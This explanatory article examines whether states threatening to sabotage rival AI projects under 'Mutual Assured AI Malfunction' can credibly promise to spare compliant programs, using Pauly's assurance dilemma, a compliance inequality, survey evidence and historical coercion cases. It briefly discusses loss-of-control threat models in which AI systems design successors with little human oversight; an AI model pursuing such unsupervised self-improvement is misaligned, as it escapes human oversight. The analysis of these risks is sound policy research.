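# Promises to Spare Compliant AI Programs Under a Threat of Sabotage

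## Threats to disable rival AI projects and the promise they imply

Since 2025, several strategists have argued that governments may threaten to disable foreign artificial intelligence (AI) projects that come close to giving one state a decisive advantage over the others. In this debate, sabotage ranges from hidden interference to an open cyberattack or missile strike. The best-known version of this argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

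A threat to disable a rival's AI project is a form of coercion, the use of threats to change what someone else does. Like other coercive threats, it implies a promise. The state making the threat (the threatening state) warns its rival (the threatened state) that it will sabotage a project that goes too far, and implies that it will spare one that stops short. The threatened state has a reason to stop only if it believes both the warning and the promise. If its leaders expect sabotage whatever they do, restraint would slow their project without protecting it.

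### Why a state might threaten a rival's AI project

The motive that strategists discuss most is fear of domination. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider the prospect of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that vastly exceed human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry more about speed than about any single weapon. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new military technology faster than its rivals could answer it. It might even find a way around nuclear deterrence, which depends on each nuclear power being able to destroy an attacker in return. They argue that states can live with most military gaps, but that this one could leave the weaker side at the mercy of the stronger.

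They think the most plausible route to dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems research and design their own successors. They cite Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either side could pull so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could suffice once recursion begins, because the leader could then expand its research effort enormously while the rival could not. Their answer depends on their estimate of how fast a recursion would run, and nobody has yet observed a full one.

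It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would turn into power. Jacob Stokes considers this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that a state that built AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and could sometimes fail to do so. But a government could act on its beliefs about any of this even if they were wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), written for the RAND Corporation, Frelinger and Mueller trace much of the danger to states racing because they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The same belief would give a state that is falling behind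 a motive for sabotage.

A government might also fear that its rival will lose control of the system it builds. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence in the near term, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. Many researchers would put the odds far lower, but a government can worry without being certain. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion, in which each system shapes the next with little human oversight, would alarm even the allies of the state that attempted it. Because friendly intentions do not ease this fear, a threatening state that holds it will care about how the threatened state runs its project at least as much as about the project's purpose.

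### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They presented it both as a description of where the AI powers already stand and as something that states could build into a stable arrangement. The United States and China could each threaten the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war, attacking now because it expects its rivals to grow stronger, if it lost hope of disrupting their projects or stealing their best models.

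Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Delaney's restatement of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes strikes on energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja think rival AI projects are easy targets for now. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

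The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, so a government that has not ordered one can usually expect its adversary to know. Under MAIM, rivals would disrupt a project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat, so a threatened state's safety depends on what foreign officials believe about its data centers as well as on what happens inside them.

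The main trigger for sabotage in the proposal is intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the clear case as a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI without human involvement. They want states to build an escalation ladder around this trigger, starting with milder interference and signaling a willingness to go further. They also call for talks among several states to clarify and update the limits, and for transparency measures such as location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Critics object that the limits remain too vague to deter anyone, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some ambiguity can help deterrence.

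Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) also advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend that the United States build a more resilient AI sector that could withstand the transition to AGI. Both approaches have drawbacks, but the MAIM advice makes the promise to spare compliant projects especially important, because a state that follows it leaves its data centers open to attack and relies on its rivals to hold back.

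Hendrycks and Khoja address projects below the trigger mostly indirectly. They write that tying threats to recursion would encourage a rival to choose less risky methods, and that states could enforce agreements by disabling advances that violate them. Both claims presuppose that a state which chooses the safer methods, or keeps the agreement, escapes sabotage. Their essay contains no explicit promise of this and no discussion of how a threatened state could come to trust one. Yet they insist elsewhere that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. A government that distrusts a rival's promises about superintelligence has little reason to trust its promises about sabotage.

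In Threat of Sabotage, one of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios for the coming years, AI development stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects, much as in MAIM. They think this would remain stable only while states could monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI systems away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. They list what might move states from such a standoff to a verified agreement as an open research question, and give "mechanisms for credible non-aggression" as an example.

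### The promise inside the threat

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threat needs such a promise. He wrote that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it comes with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't." A threat is meant to give someone a choice, and a person who expects to be shot either way has none. In the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he noted that the victim has to know what the other side wants and may also need assurance about what it does not want.

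Schelling saw that a threat made without an assurance could backfire, because an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more incentive to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. By the same reasoning, a government that expects its AI projects to be sabotaged regardless may hurry toward a recursion, or hide its work, while it still can.

This promise is called assurance, or coercive assurance. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, defines it as a pledge, made in the context of coercion, not to punish once the target has met the demand. The pledge can be implicit, since any threat that makes a demand implies one. Pauly gives an example of a threat that lacked it. During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, someone asked a senior Bush administration official what Iran should learn from the war, and the official answered, "Take a number." The official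 didn't say how Iran's leaders could avoid the same fate.

Political scientists also use the word assurance for other promises, which Pauly distinguishes from the promise inside a coercive threat. A state that gives an ally a guarantee commits to defend it. A state that signs a non-aggression pact or promises neutrality is saying it means no harm, and it makes no threat. A state making a coercive threat does mean harm under stated conditions, and it must convince the threatened state that it is ready to strike if those conditions are met and to refrain if they aren't. Steps that make the threat more believable tend to make the promise less so, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. He also distinguishes coercive assurance from a reward, because a state that lifts its threat after compliance has withheld a punishment but given the other side nothing new.

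How hard the promise is to convey depends on what the threat demands. Deterrence means threatening someone to keep them from starting something. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced, means threatening someone to make them act or stop what they are already doing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, since the other side decides whether to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and it can be unclear how much it demands. Schelling observed that "Stop where you are" is simple, but "Go back" invites the question "How far?"

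The promise to spare a side that complies is easier to believe in deterrence, because the threatening side visibly keeps it every day that the other side stays behind the line and nobody shoots. A party that yields to a compellent threat has no such evidence. If it retreats a mile, it must wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow, and Schelling thought that little short of a long record of kept assurances could settle that doubt in advance.

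Demanding that a state never begin an intelligence recursion is deterrence, while demanding that it shut down a recursion in progress, dismantle a data center or admit foreign inspectors is compellence. A state facing compellence will reasonably ask whether more demands will follow. Delaying a threat can turn deterrence into compellence, because a government that announces its limit only after a rival has automated most of its AI research may have to ask the rival to retreat.

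Pauly argues that scholars and officials have long attended to the threat and neglected the promise it implies. In the studies he cites, American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers counted, and stronger states in general got what they demanded in 36 percent of cases. Threats can fail for many reasons, so these figures alone do not show that weak assurances were the cause. Pauly bases that claim on the history of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He also found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that American administrations have published since 1987.

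### What would count as a compliant program

A compliant AI program stays below the threshold, the level or kind of AI development that the threatening state says it will not tolerate, and is open enough for others to verify this. Under MAIM, sabotage depends on how other states perceive a project, and a secret one would look dangerous to them even if it stayed below the threshold. Openness would not protect a project that crossed the threshold, because it would give rivals good evidence for acting.

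If recursion is the threshold, a compliant state could continue a great deal of AI work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the original paper's definition of recursion, which sets it apart from "current AI-assisted AI R&D," so a laboratory whose human researchers direct AI tools would be permitted. Projects in which people still sign off on work that AI systems have designed and carried out are harder to classify. Such projects are no longer a remote prospect. Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that AI development was accelerating partly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A state promising to spare projects short of full autonomy would need to specify how much human direction is enough, and inspectors would need some way to observe it.

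Private companies also do much of the most advanced work. To comply, a government would have to control its own laboratories, restrain domestic firms, and answer to other governments for what those firms do.

### What governments have declared

In news reports up to early October 2026, no government appears to have openly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project for crossing a stated threshold, or promised to spare a project that stays below one. Governments may have exchanged such warnings privately.

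Think tanks have gone further than officials. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes's study discusses sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. The headline makes the proposal sound more like a call for bombing than those passages do. Stokes served in the Obama administration, but his study does not state American policy. CNAS also urged Washington to create diplomatic channels with China on AI, and noted that the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

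In September 2026, President Trump wrote that the United States was leading China and all others in AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Republic World reported. That month, China's Foreign Ministry called for open and inclusive AI and warned against confrontation and vicious competition. Neither statement set a limit on what the other country might build, so a rival could not learn from either one where it would be safe to stop.

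## When complying is worth the risk for the threatened state

A threatened state cannot be certain that a rival will spare its program if it complies. Pauly treats every concession to a threat as a bet that the punishment will not follow. Whether the bet is worth taking depends on what the state keeps by complying, what it could gain by crossing the threshold, and how likely sabotage seems if it complies and if it does not. Simple algebra relates these quantities and shows that a threatening state can get less compliance by making its threat more believable.

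### The compliance inequality

Suppose the threatened state chooses once whether to stay below the threshold or cross it. Let B be the value of the program it may keep if it complies, and V the extra value of crossing. If sabotage comes, the state loses its program and suffers a further loss L, which could include wrecked power plants, dead engineers or a wider conflict. Let p be the chance of sabotage if the state crosses, and q the chance if it complies. Both are estimates by the threatened state's leaders, who may misjudge what the threatening state intends.

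If the state complies, it keeps B with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so complying is worth (1 − q)B − qL on average. If it crosses, it gets B + V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so crossing is worth (1 − p)(B + V) − pL. Complying is worth at least as much as crossing when

(p − q)(B + L) ≥ (1 − p)V

The left side is the protection the state gains by complying, which is the fall in the chance of sabotage multiplied by everything the state would lose to it. The right side is what the state gives up by complying, which is the extra value of crossing multiplied by the chance of getting away with it.

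If B = 40, L = 60 and V = 100, then B + L = V and the inequality reduces to q ≤ 2p − 1. These numbers, like all the values of B, V, L, p and q below, are illustrative and are not estimates for a real program. If the leaders put p at 0.7, they comply as long as q is no higher than 0.4. If they put p at 0.8, they tolerate a q of up to 0.6, so complying can be worth the risk even when the promise is quite doubtful.

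A promise is not enough if the threat is weak. With the same values, leaders who put p below 0.5 would cross even if they trusted the promise completely. Even a severe threat needs a promise. Raising L from 60 to 160 lifts the highest tolerable q at p = 0.7 from 0.4 to 0.55, but no loss, however large, could lift it to 0.7, because complying would then make the state no safer. Pauly reaches the same view from the history of coercion, arguing that states accept a higher risk of punishment after conceding when the threatened punishment is more severe, but that they do not concede once they conclude that it will come anyway.

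By his account, Iraq reached that conclusion in the 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, it destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programs and admitted inspectors, though it never made a full disclosure. Its leaders came to believe that compliance would not end the economic sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." On that view, the inspectors brought Iraq no benefit, and he chose defiance.

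With AI, V may be the hardest quantity to outweigh. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the threatened cost must exceed the net gain from crossing. MIRI doubts that MAIM meets this condition, because the proposal's proponents describe the prize as global dominance and the danger of falling behind as subjugation or destruction. If V were 900 instead of 100, p would have to reach 0.9 for even a perfect promise to secure compliance.

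MIRI also expects sabotage to delay AI projects more often than it ends them. Developers could restore a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Leaders are less deterred by an attack their project could survive. Suppose they expect an attack with probability 0.9 but give it only an even chance of ending their project. If a failed attack does little harm, p is effectively 0.45, which is too low for any promise to matter with the original values.

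Supporters of MAIM can answer that governments would fear a conflict more than they want the prize. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists, among the premises the argument needs, that the United States would rather concede some AI development than go to war with China. In the inequality, this means that L is large compared with V, but it doesn't settle the value of q. None of MIRI's seven conditions concerns what happens to a state that complies, although MIRI ends by calling for research on credible promises to share AI's benefits. A threatening state could monitor its rival closely and be able and willing to attack, yet still fail to deter it because the rival expected an attack whether or not it complied.

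The inequality is a simplification. Leaders may not weigh average outcomes, and MIRI points out that a cautious government might avoid a high chance of losing a huge investment even when the average favors the gamble. Such a government would presumably dislike a doubtful promise as well. The inequality also doesn't show that B depends partly on whether the threatening state accepts the same limit. If the threatened state stops and its rival goes on to cross the threshold, the program the threatened state kept may be worth very little. This is one reason MAIM's proponents want the threats to be mutual.

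### The assurance dilemma

A threatening state wants p to be high and q to be low, but many steps that raise p also raise q. Pauly built his theory of the assurance dilemma around this trade-off, first in the article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t* (2024) and then in his book. He observes that a coercer could prove it will not use its stick by throwing it away, but then nobody would fear it.

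Sometimes the trade-off is gradual, because as a state grows stronger than its target, it can carry out its threats more easily and has less to stop it from hurting the target after the target complies. At other times it is sudden, as when a state strengthens its threat by giving up control over whether the punishment goes ahead, for instance by recruiting allies who can punish on their own. Pauly traces the fear of punishment after compliance to several causes, from insincerity to quarrels over other issues.

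Suppose a threatening state acquires a new means of sabotage, such as a way to corrupt the threatened state's training runs while leaving few traces. The threatened state's leaders raise their estimate of p from 0.7 to 0.8. They also expect that the threatening state will be tempted to use such a cheap, hard-to-detect tool on a compliant program, so they raise q from 0.3 to 0.65. With B = 40, L = 60 and V = 100 as before, their choice changes as follows.

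| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sabotage if the state crosses (p) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance of sabotage if the state complies (q) | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Highest q at which the state complies | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average value of complying | 10 | −25 |
| Average value of crossing | 0 | −20 |

The threat no longer works, even though it has become more believable. Complying and crossing are both worse for the threatened state than before, but the value of complying has fallen by 35 points and the value of crossing by only 20.

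More capable threats do not always backfire in this way. With these values, every 0.1 added to p raises the highest tolerable q by 0.2, so a new capability helps the threatening state if it raises q by less than twice as much as it raises p. (In general, the multiple is 1 + V/(B + L).) Whether the dilemma defeats a particular threat therefore depends on how likely the threatened state's leaders think it is that each new capability would be used against a state that had complied.

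The dilemma is one explanation for the low success rates that Pauly reports, including the finding that stronger states get what they demand in only 36 percent of cases. Their strength makes their threats believable, but it also leaves the target unsure what would restrain them after it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) draws on Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's study of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes.

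Other explanations fit the same record. Some scholars argue that a dominant state can carry out its threats so easily that they reveal little about its resolve, and others point to the target's misperceptions. The political scientist Todd Sechser argues that weak states resist to look tough and so discourage future demands. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler account, in which a target resists because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does. If they are right, q should cover new demands as well as sabotage, since either could reduce the program the state hoped to keep.

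Coercion has also succeeded more often over nuclear weapons programs than these averages suggest. Pauly counts 21 attempts to curb such programs by threatening sanctions or military force, and finds that 15 of them, or 71 percent, won some concession. His definition of a concession is generous and includes closing one facility or pausing temporarily. He credits the result partly to inventive ways of making the promise believable, but accepts that the success rate alone is not evidence for or against his theory. He also points to a selection effect, in which coercing states that cannot make their promises believable rarely win concessions. The record therefore contains fewer broken promises than threatened states' fears would suggest.

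### An experiment on power and restraint

Historical cases make it hard to separate the effect of power on the threat from its effect on the promise. Cebul and colleagues tried to do so in a March 2018 survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

The respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands. Japan administers the islands and calls them the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the story explain that this means provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

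The researchers varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Every respondent read that in 2020 China had settled a dispute with Vietnam by dividing the Paracel Islands between them. Some then read that China had kept to the deal for the five years since, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

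Each respondent then acted as an adviser to the American government. To assess the threat, respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely China was to contest the American military presence if Washington refused the demand. To assess the promise, they rated on another five-point scale how likely China was to do so later even if Washington gave in. Finally, they chose one of four responses to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the average change in the answers, in points on each scale.

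| What respondents read about China | Belief in its promise | Belief in its threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has military superiority in the region | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| It kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No detectable effect | −0.29 |

As the researchers had predicted, respondents found a stronger China's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less believable. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and respondents who read about it were about 13 percent less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues suggest that such a record might help because it can indicate that a state's aims are limited, and because it gives the state a reputation that it would lose by breaking its word.

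In this experiment, a stronger China still met less resistance overall. The researchers estimated that greater power made China's promise less believable, which increased resistance, but also made its threat more believable, which reduced resistance by more. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both respondents' beliefs and their willingness to resist.

The result is consistent with the inequality. With the illustrative numbers, extra power helps as long as it raises q by less than twice as much as it raises p. In the survey, belief in the promise fell by less than half as much as belief in the threat rose, though the comparison is loose because answers on a five-point scale are not probabilities. The typical respondent also thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so that belief had plenty of room to rise. Cebul and colleagues suspect that when a threat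 is already highly believable, more power might do little to strengthen that belief and still make the promise less believable. They think the United States is often in this position, but their experiment did not test it.

The effects were modest. The 0.34 rise in belief in the promise is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much answers vary, and the 0.18 fall is about a seventh of one. Most of the variation between respondents came from other sources.

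The public's answers may also be a poor guide to how governments would react. Cebul and colleagues note that officials tend to think further ahead and consider an opponent's point of view more carefully than ordinary citizens do. They argue that this makes the survey a hard test, because citizens are more likely to focus on the immediate threat and ignore what follows compliance. Results were similar among respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. The researchers expect officials to react in the same direction, though perhaps more or less strongly.

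Even with a better sample, the scenario would differ from a threat against an AI program. The respondents decided about islands administered by an ally, while a government facing sabotage would decide about a program it might regard as essential to its survival. They also learned as fact that China had kept its earlier deal. A real government would have to judge its rival's record from disputed evidence, and no state yet has a public record of sparing AI programs that met its demands.

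### Whether halting costs as much as sabotage

In the RAND Corporation's first response to MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised an objection that would apply even to a perfect promise. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as writing that "[h]alting one's AI development would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering a MAIM attack, because the state loses its program in both cases.

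In the inequality, a state that complies and escapes sabotage has B, and a state that suffers sabotage has −L. If these are equal, B + L is zero, and since neither B nor L can be negative, both must be zero. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so the state crosses if it sees any chance of success. A believable promise would make no difference, because the state would be no better off if its rival spared it.

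The objection holds when a threat demands a complete halt and would damage only the project. A threatening state can overcome it by raising L. MIRI thinks states relying on MAIM would probably have to do this by threatening targets outside the AI sector or wider hostilities, and warns that such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

The safer option is to raise B by letting the threatened state keep something it values. Suppose a state's AI ambitions are worth 140 in total, with L = 60 and p = 0.7. If it may keep a program worth 40, it tolerates a q of up to 0.4, as in the original example. If it must give up everything, B falls to 0 and V rises to 140, and the state complies with the same threat only if q is zero, meaning the promise to spare it is completely reliable.

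This affects where a threatening state should set the threshold. A limit on intelligence recursion would leave the threatened state with its existing AI systems and with research that people direct, which may be worth a great deal. MIRI favors earlier limits, for example on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centers, because other states could monitor these more easily, but earlier limits would leave the threatened state with less. If B fell to 10 and V rose to 130, the highest tolerable q at p = 0.7 would drop from 0.4 to about 0.14. Better monitoring could make up for this, since raising p to 0.8 would bring the highest tolerable q back to about 0.43. It might also lower q, because a state that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack a compliant program by mistake.

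In reply to the RAND objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a rival determined to pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences. Escalating interference and threats tied to recursion, they say, could still push this rival toward safer methods. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, even if no sabotage took place, leaving less for research. If it hardened its projects and refused transparency and talks, it would confirm its hostile intentions to other states. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist against such a response.

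This reply meets the objection only where it suggests that a rival could turn to safer methods. A state that may do so keeps a program worth having, so B is no longer zero. But that works only if the rival trusts other states to leave the safer program alone. The cost of hardening slows a project whether or not anyone makes a promise, but it doesn't give the government a reason to stop. The argument about intentions could even raise q. A compliant state that doubts the promise has good reason to protect its data centers, and its rivals might take that protection as evidence of a bid for dominance unless it kept its program open to inspection.

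Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since proposed that the United States and China instead formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that both become more resilient. He criticizes MAIM on the grounds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, which would keep p low. He also thinks that intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, so both sides could easily misjudge what they saw, which would raise q. If both criticisms hold, the threatened state would have little reason to comply.

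An unconditional commitment would lower q, but it would lower p as well, so it would reassure a rival without pressuring it. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute dominance. If he is wrong and a single breakthrough could decide the contest, the temptation to cross would be much greater, and the commitment would do nothing to reduce it. He also concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

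### Demands not to start and demands to stop

Schelling argued that a promise is easier to believe in deterrence than in compellence. In these terms, the difference is in how well a state can estimate q, the chance that it will be sabotaged even if it complies. A state that has stayed below the threshold can lower its estimate with every year that passes without sabotage, while a state told to stop something has no such record and has to guess.

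The state's rival may also have already started punishing it. Pauly notes that a state using compellence often has to begin the punishment to show that it is serious, and must then persuade the target that the punishment will end. Suppose one government demands that another shut down a recursion and has already begun to disrupt its data centers. The threatened state must believe that the attacks will stop once it shuts the recursion down, and that its rival will withdraw from any networks it has entered. A state facing a purely deterrent threat has to believe only that its rival will continue to refrain from attacking.

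Sabotage already carried out can also weaken the threat. Suppose that early sabotage has destroyed half of what the state had to lose, so that B + L falls from 100 to 50 while V stays at 100. At p = 0.7, the highest tolerable q drops from 0.4 to 0.1. Losses already suffered no longer affect the decision, so the state has less to protect by giving in. This is a reason to keep the early steps of an escalation ladder mild, since interference that does little damage can show resolve and still leave the threatened state with a program worth saving.

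Much of the evidence that strong states often fail at coercion comes from compellence, including Pauly's figure of 36 percent. Cebul and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the American promise not to attack a Soviet Union that stayed within its limits seemed easy to believe. Since then, the United States has more often tried to make weaker states change their behavior, and has had more trouble making its promises believable. A threat against starting a recursion may therefore be more likely to succeed than this evidence suggests, if the threatening state makes it early enough.

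That advantage lasts only while the threatening state stays where it is. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of how the United States failed to keep China out of the Korean War. The American threat was meant to deter, but on October 7, 1950, American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between South and North Korea. Mao Zedong took the advance as proof of aggressive intent, dismissed later American promises of restraint, and concluded that war was coming whatever China did.

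Years without an attack are also weaker evidence of safety for a program just short of the threshold than for one far below it. MIRI argues that under a limit on recursion, permitted work would be extremely close to a decisive advantage. A threatening state that fears acting too late would have most reason to attack a program near the line, so that program's leaders could take little comfort from their rival having left a more modest program alone for years.

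MIRI's experience with policy games suggests that rivals may sabotage a state's AI projects even if it complies. In the two exercises it describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI cautions that the sample is small, and players may take risks that governments would not. But if real governments sabotaged each other as routinely, a state that complied would delay its own projects and gain little protection.

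## Why a state might strike a program that has complied

In the inequality, q is the threatened state's estimate of the probability that it will be sabotaged after complying. Pauly gives four reasons why leaders might think this probability is high. The threatening state may never have meant its promise, or it may be threatening the same punishment in several disputes at once. An actor it does not control may strike. Or the threatened state's compliance may reveal something that changes the threatening state's mind. Only the first reason requires bad faith, so a government could sincerely promise to spare a program and still attack it.

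### A demand made in bad faith

A government that has already decided to attack can gain by making a demand first. Troops massing on a border look much the same whether they are there to threaten or to invade, so negotiations can hide preparations for war. Japan kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had decided to fight. After the attack, the government can also claim that it offered its victim a way out.

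A state can also gain by punishing a rival that has just conceded, because the concession may have left the rival weaker and other adversaries may be watching. In 1975, Cambodia seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* and then released its crew of about 40. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger still argued for air strikes, which he thought would discourage other governments from taking hostages.

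Both motives could arise in a dispute over AI. To show that it is complying, a state might have to disclose where its data centers are and how they get their power, which an attacker would also want to know. A state in the lead might want to slow its rivals however they behaved. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller notes that a state that had already developed AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. Such a state would see a compliant program as a competitor that could develop AGI later, and its fear of a coming shift in power could persist despite any agreement.

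### Several disputes under one punishment

A state that yields on one issue may still face punishment over another. Pauly calls demands entangled when a state faces the same punishment for refusing any of them. Schelling noticed the same problem with his children, who defied him if they saw that he was "mad already."

From the mid-1970s, the United States and other countries pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid, and they backed both demands with economic sanctions. South African leaders concluded that signing the treaty would bring no relief while apartheid continued. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, but Congress passed comprehensive sanctions over the president's veto. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and began dismantling them in 1989, mainly because apartheid was ending and the country's leaders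 did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the weapons.

A later conflict can also undo a bargain. In 2023, Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its oil revenue, which the United States had frozen in South Korean banks. The money moved to Qatar. Before Iran could spend any of it, Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

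The United States and China disagree about chips, Taiwan, espionage and military uses of AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI sector to coerce its rival or weaken the rival's economy and armed forces. A program could therefore come under attack even if its government had met every demand about AI.

This weakens the incentive to comply, as the inequality shows. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the quarrel over Taiwan will lead to an attack on the threatened state's data centers, whatever the state does about AI. This risk does not reverse the choice by itself, because it lowers the expected gains from complying and from crossing in the same proportion, but it shrinks the difference between them. With the earlier values (B = 40, L = 60 and V = 100), and with p at 0.7 and q at 0.1 for the AI dispute alone, complying is worth 30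 points more than crossing. The Taiwan risk cuts that advantage to 21 points, and a risk of 60 percent would cut it to 12.

Complying usually has drawbacks that the inequality leaves out, such as letting foreign inspectors see commercial and military secrets. If those drawbacks amounted to 15 points, the state would still comply when the risk of an attack over Taiwan was 30 percent, but not when it was 60 percent. If that attack were certain, complying over AI would bring the state only the drawbacks.

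### Spoilers

The allies that a threatening state recruits may demand more or less of the target than it does. In Pauly's account, those that would settle for less are partners, since they will accept any bargain the threatening state makes. Those that want more are potential spoilers, because they may go on punishing the target after the threatening state is satisfied.

In August 1757, during the Seven Years' War, a British garrison of 2,300 surrendered Fort William Henry to the French general Montcalm. France's Native allies had traveled hundreds of miles to fight, with plunder as their only pay. They did not accept the terms and attacked the retreating British column, causing dozens of casualties. Pauly treats the attack as a loss of control by the French rather than a trick, but the British later used it to justify brutal reprisals against Native peoples.

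Spoilers can also come from inside the threatening state. A legislature can keep a punishment going after the executive wants to end it, as Congress did with South Africa. In 2017, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. With AI, the spoiler might be an intelligence agency that has spent years getting into a rival's networks and is reluctant to leave. Mueller also raises the possibility that AI companies could attack their competitors.

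Other governments are the most obvious spoilers, since under MAIM several states would threaten one another's projects. Suppose the United States promises to spare a country's program if it stays short of recursion and open to inspection, and then keeps its word. Another power, with a weaker AI sector, fears falling behind even if the country stays within the American limit. The country's leaders put the chance of American sabotage at 0.7 if they cross and 0.1 if they comply, and the chance of sabotage by the other power at 0.2 in either case. If the two dangers are independent, the total chance of sabotage is p = 0.76 if they cross and q = 0.28 if they comply. At that p, with the same values of B, L and V, they would tolerate a q of up to 0.52, so they comply.

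But compliance may also make sabotage easier for the other power. The country has disclosed its sites, admitted inspectors and, as MAIM's proponents advise, refrained from hardening its data centers. If this raises the chance of sabotage by the other power to 0.5, while a secretive, well-protected program would still face only 0.2, then q rises to 0.55 and crossing becomes the better choice. The American promise then fails to secure compliance, even though the United States has kept it.

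A more believable American promise could persuade the leaders to comply again, but only just. If they were certain that Washington would spare them, q would fall to 0.5, barely below the limit of 0.52, and even a small further drawback to complying could change their decision.

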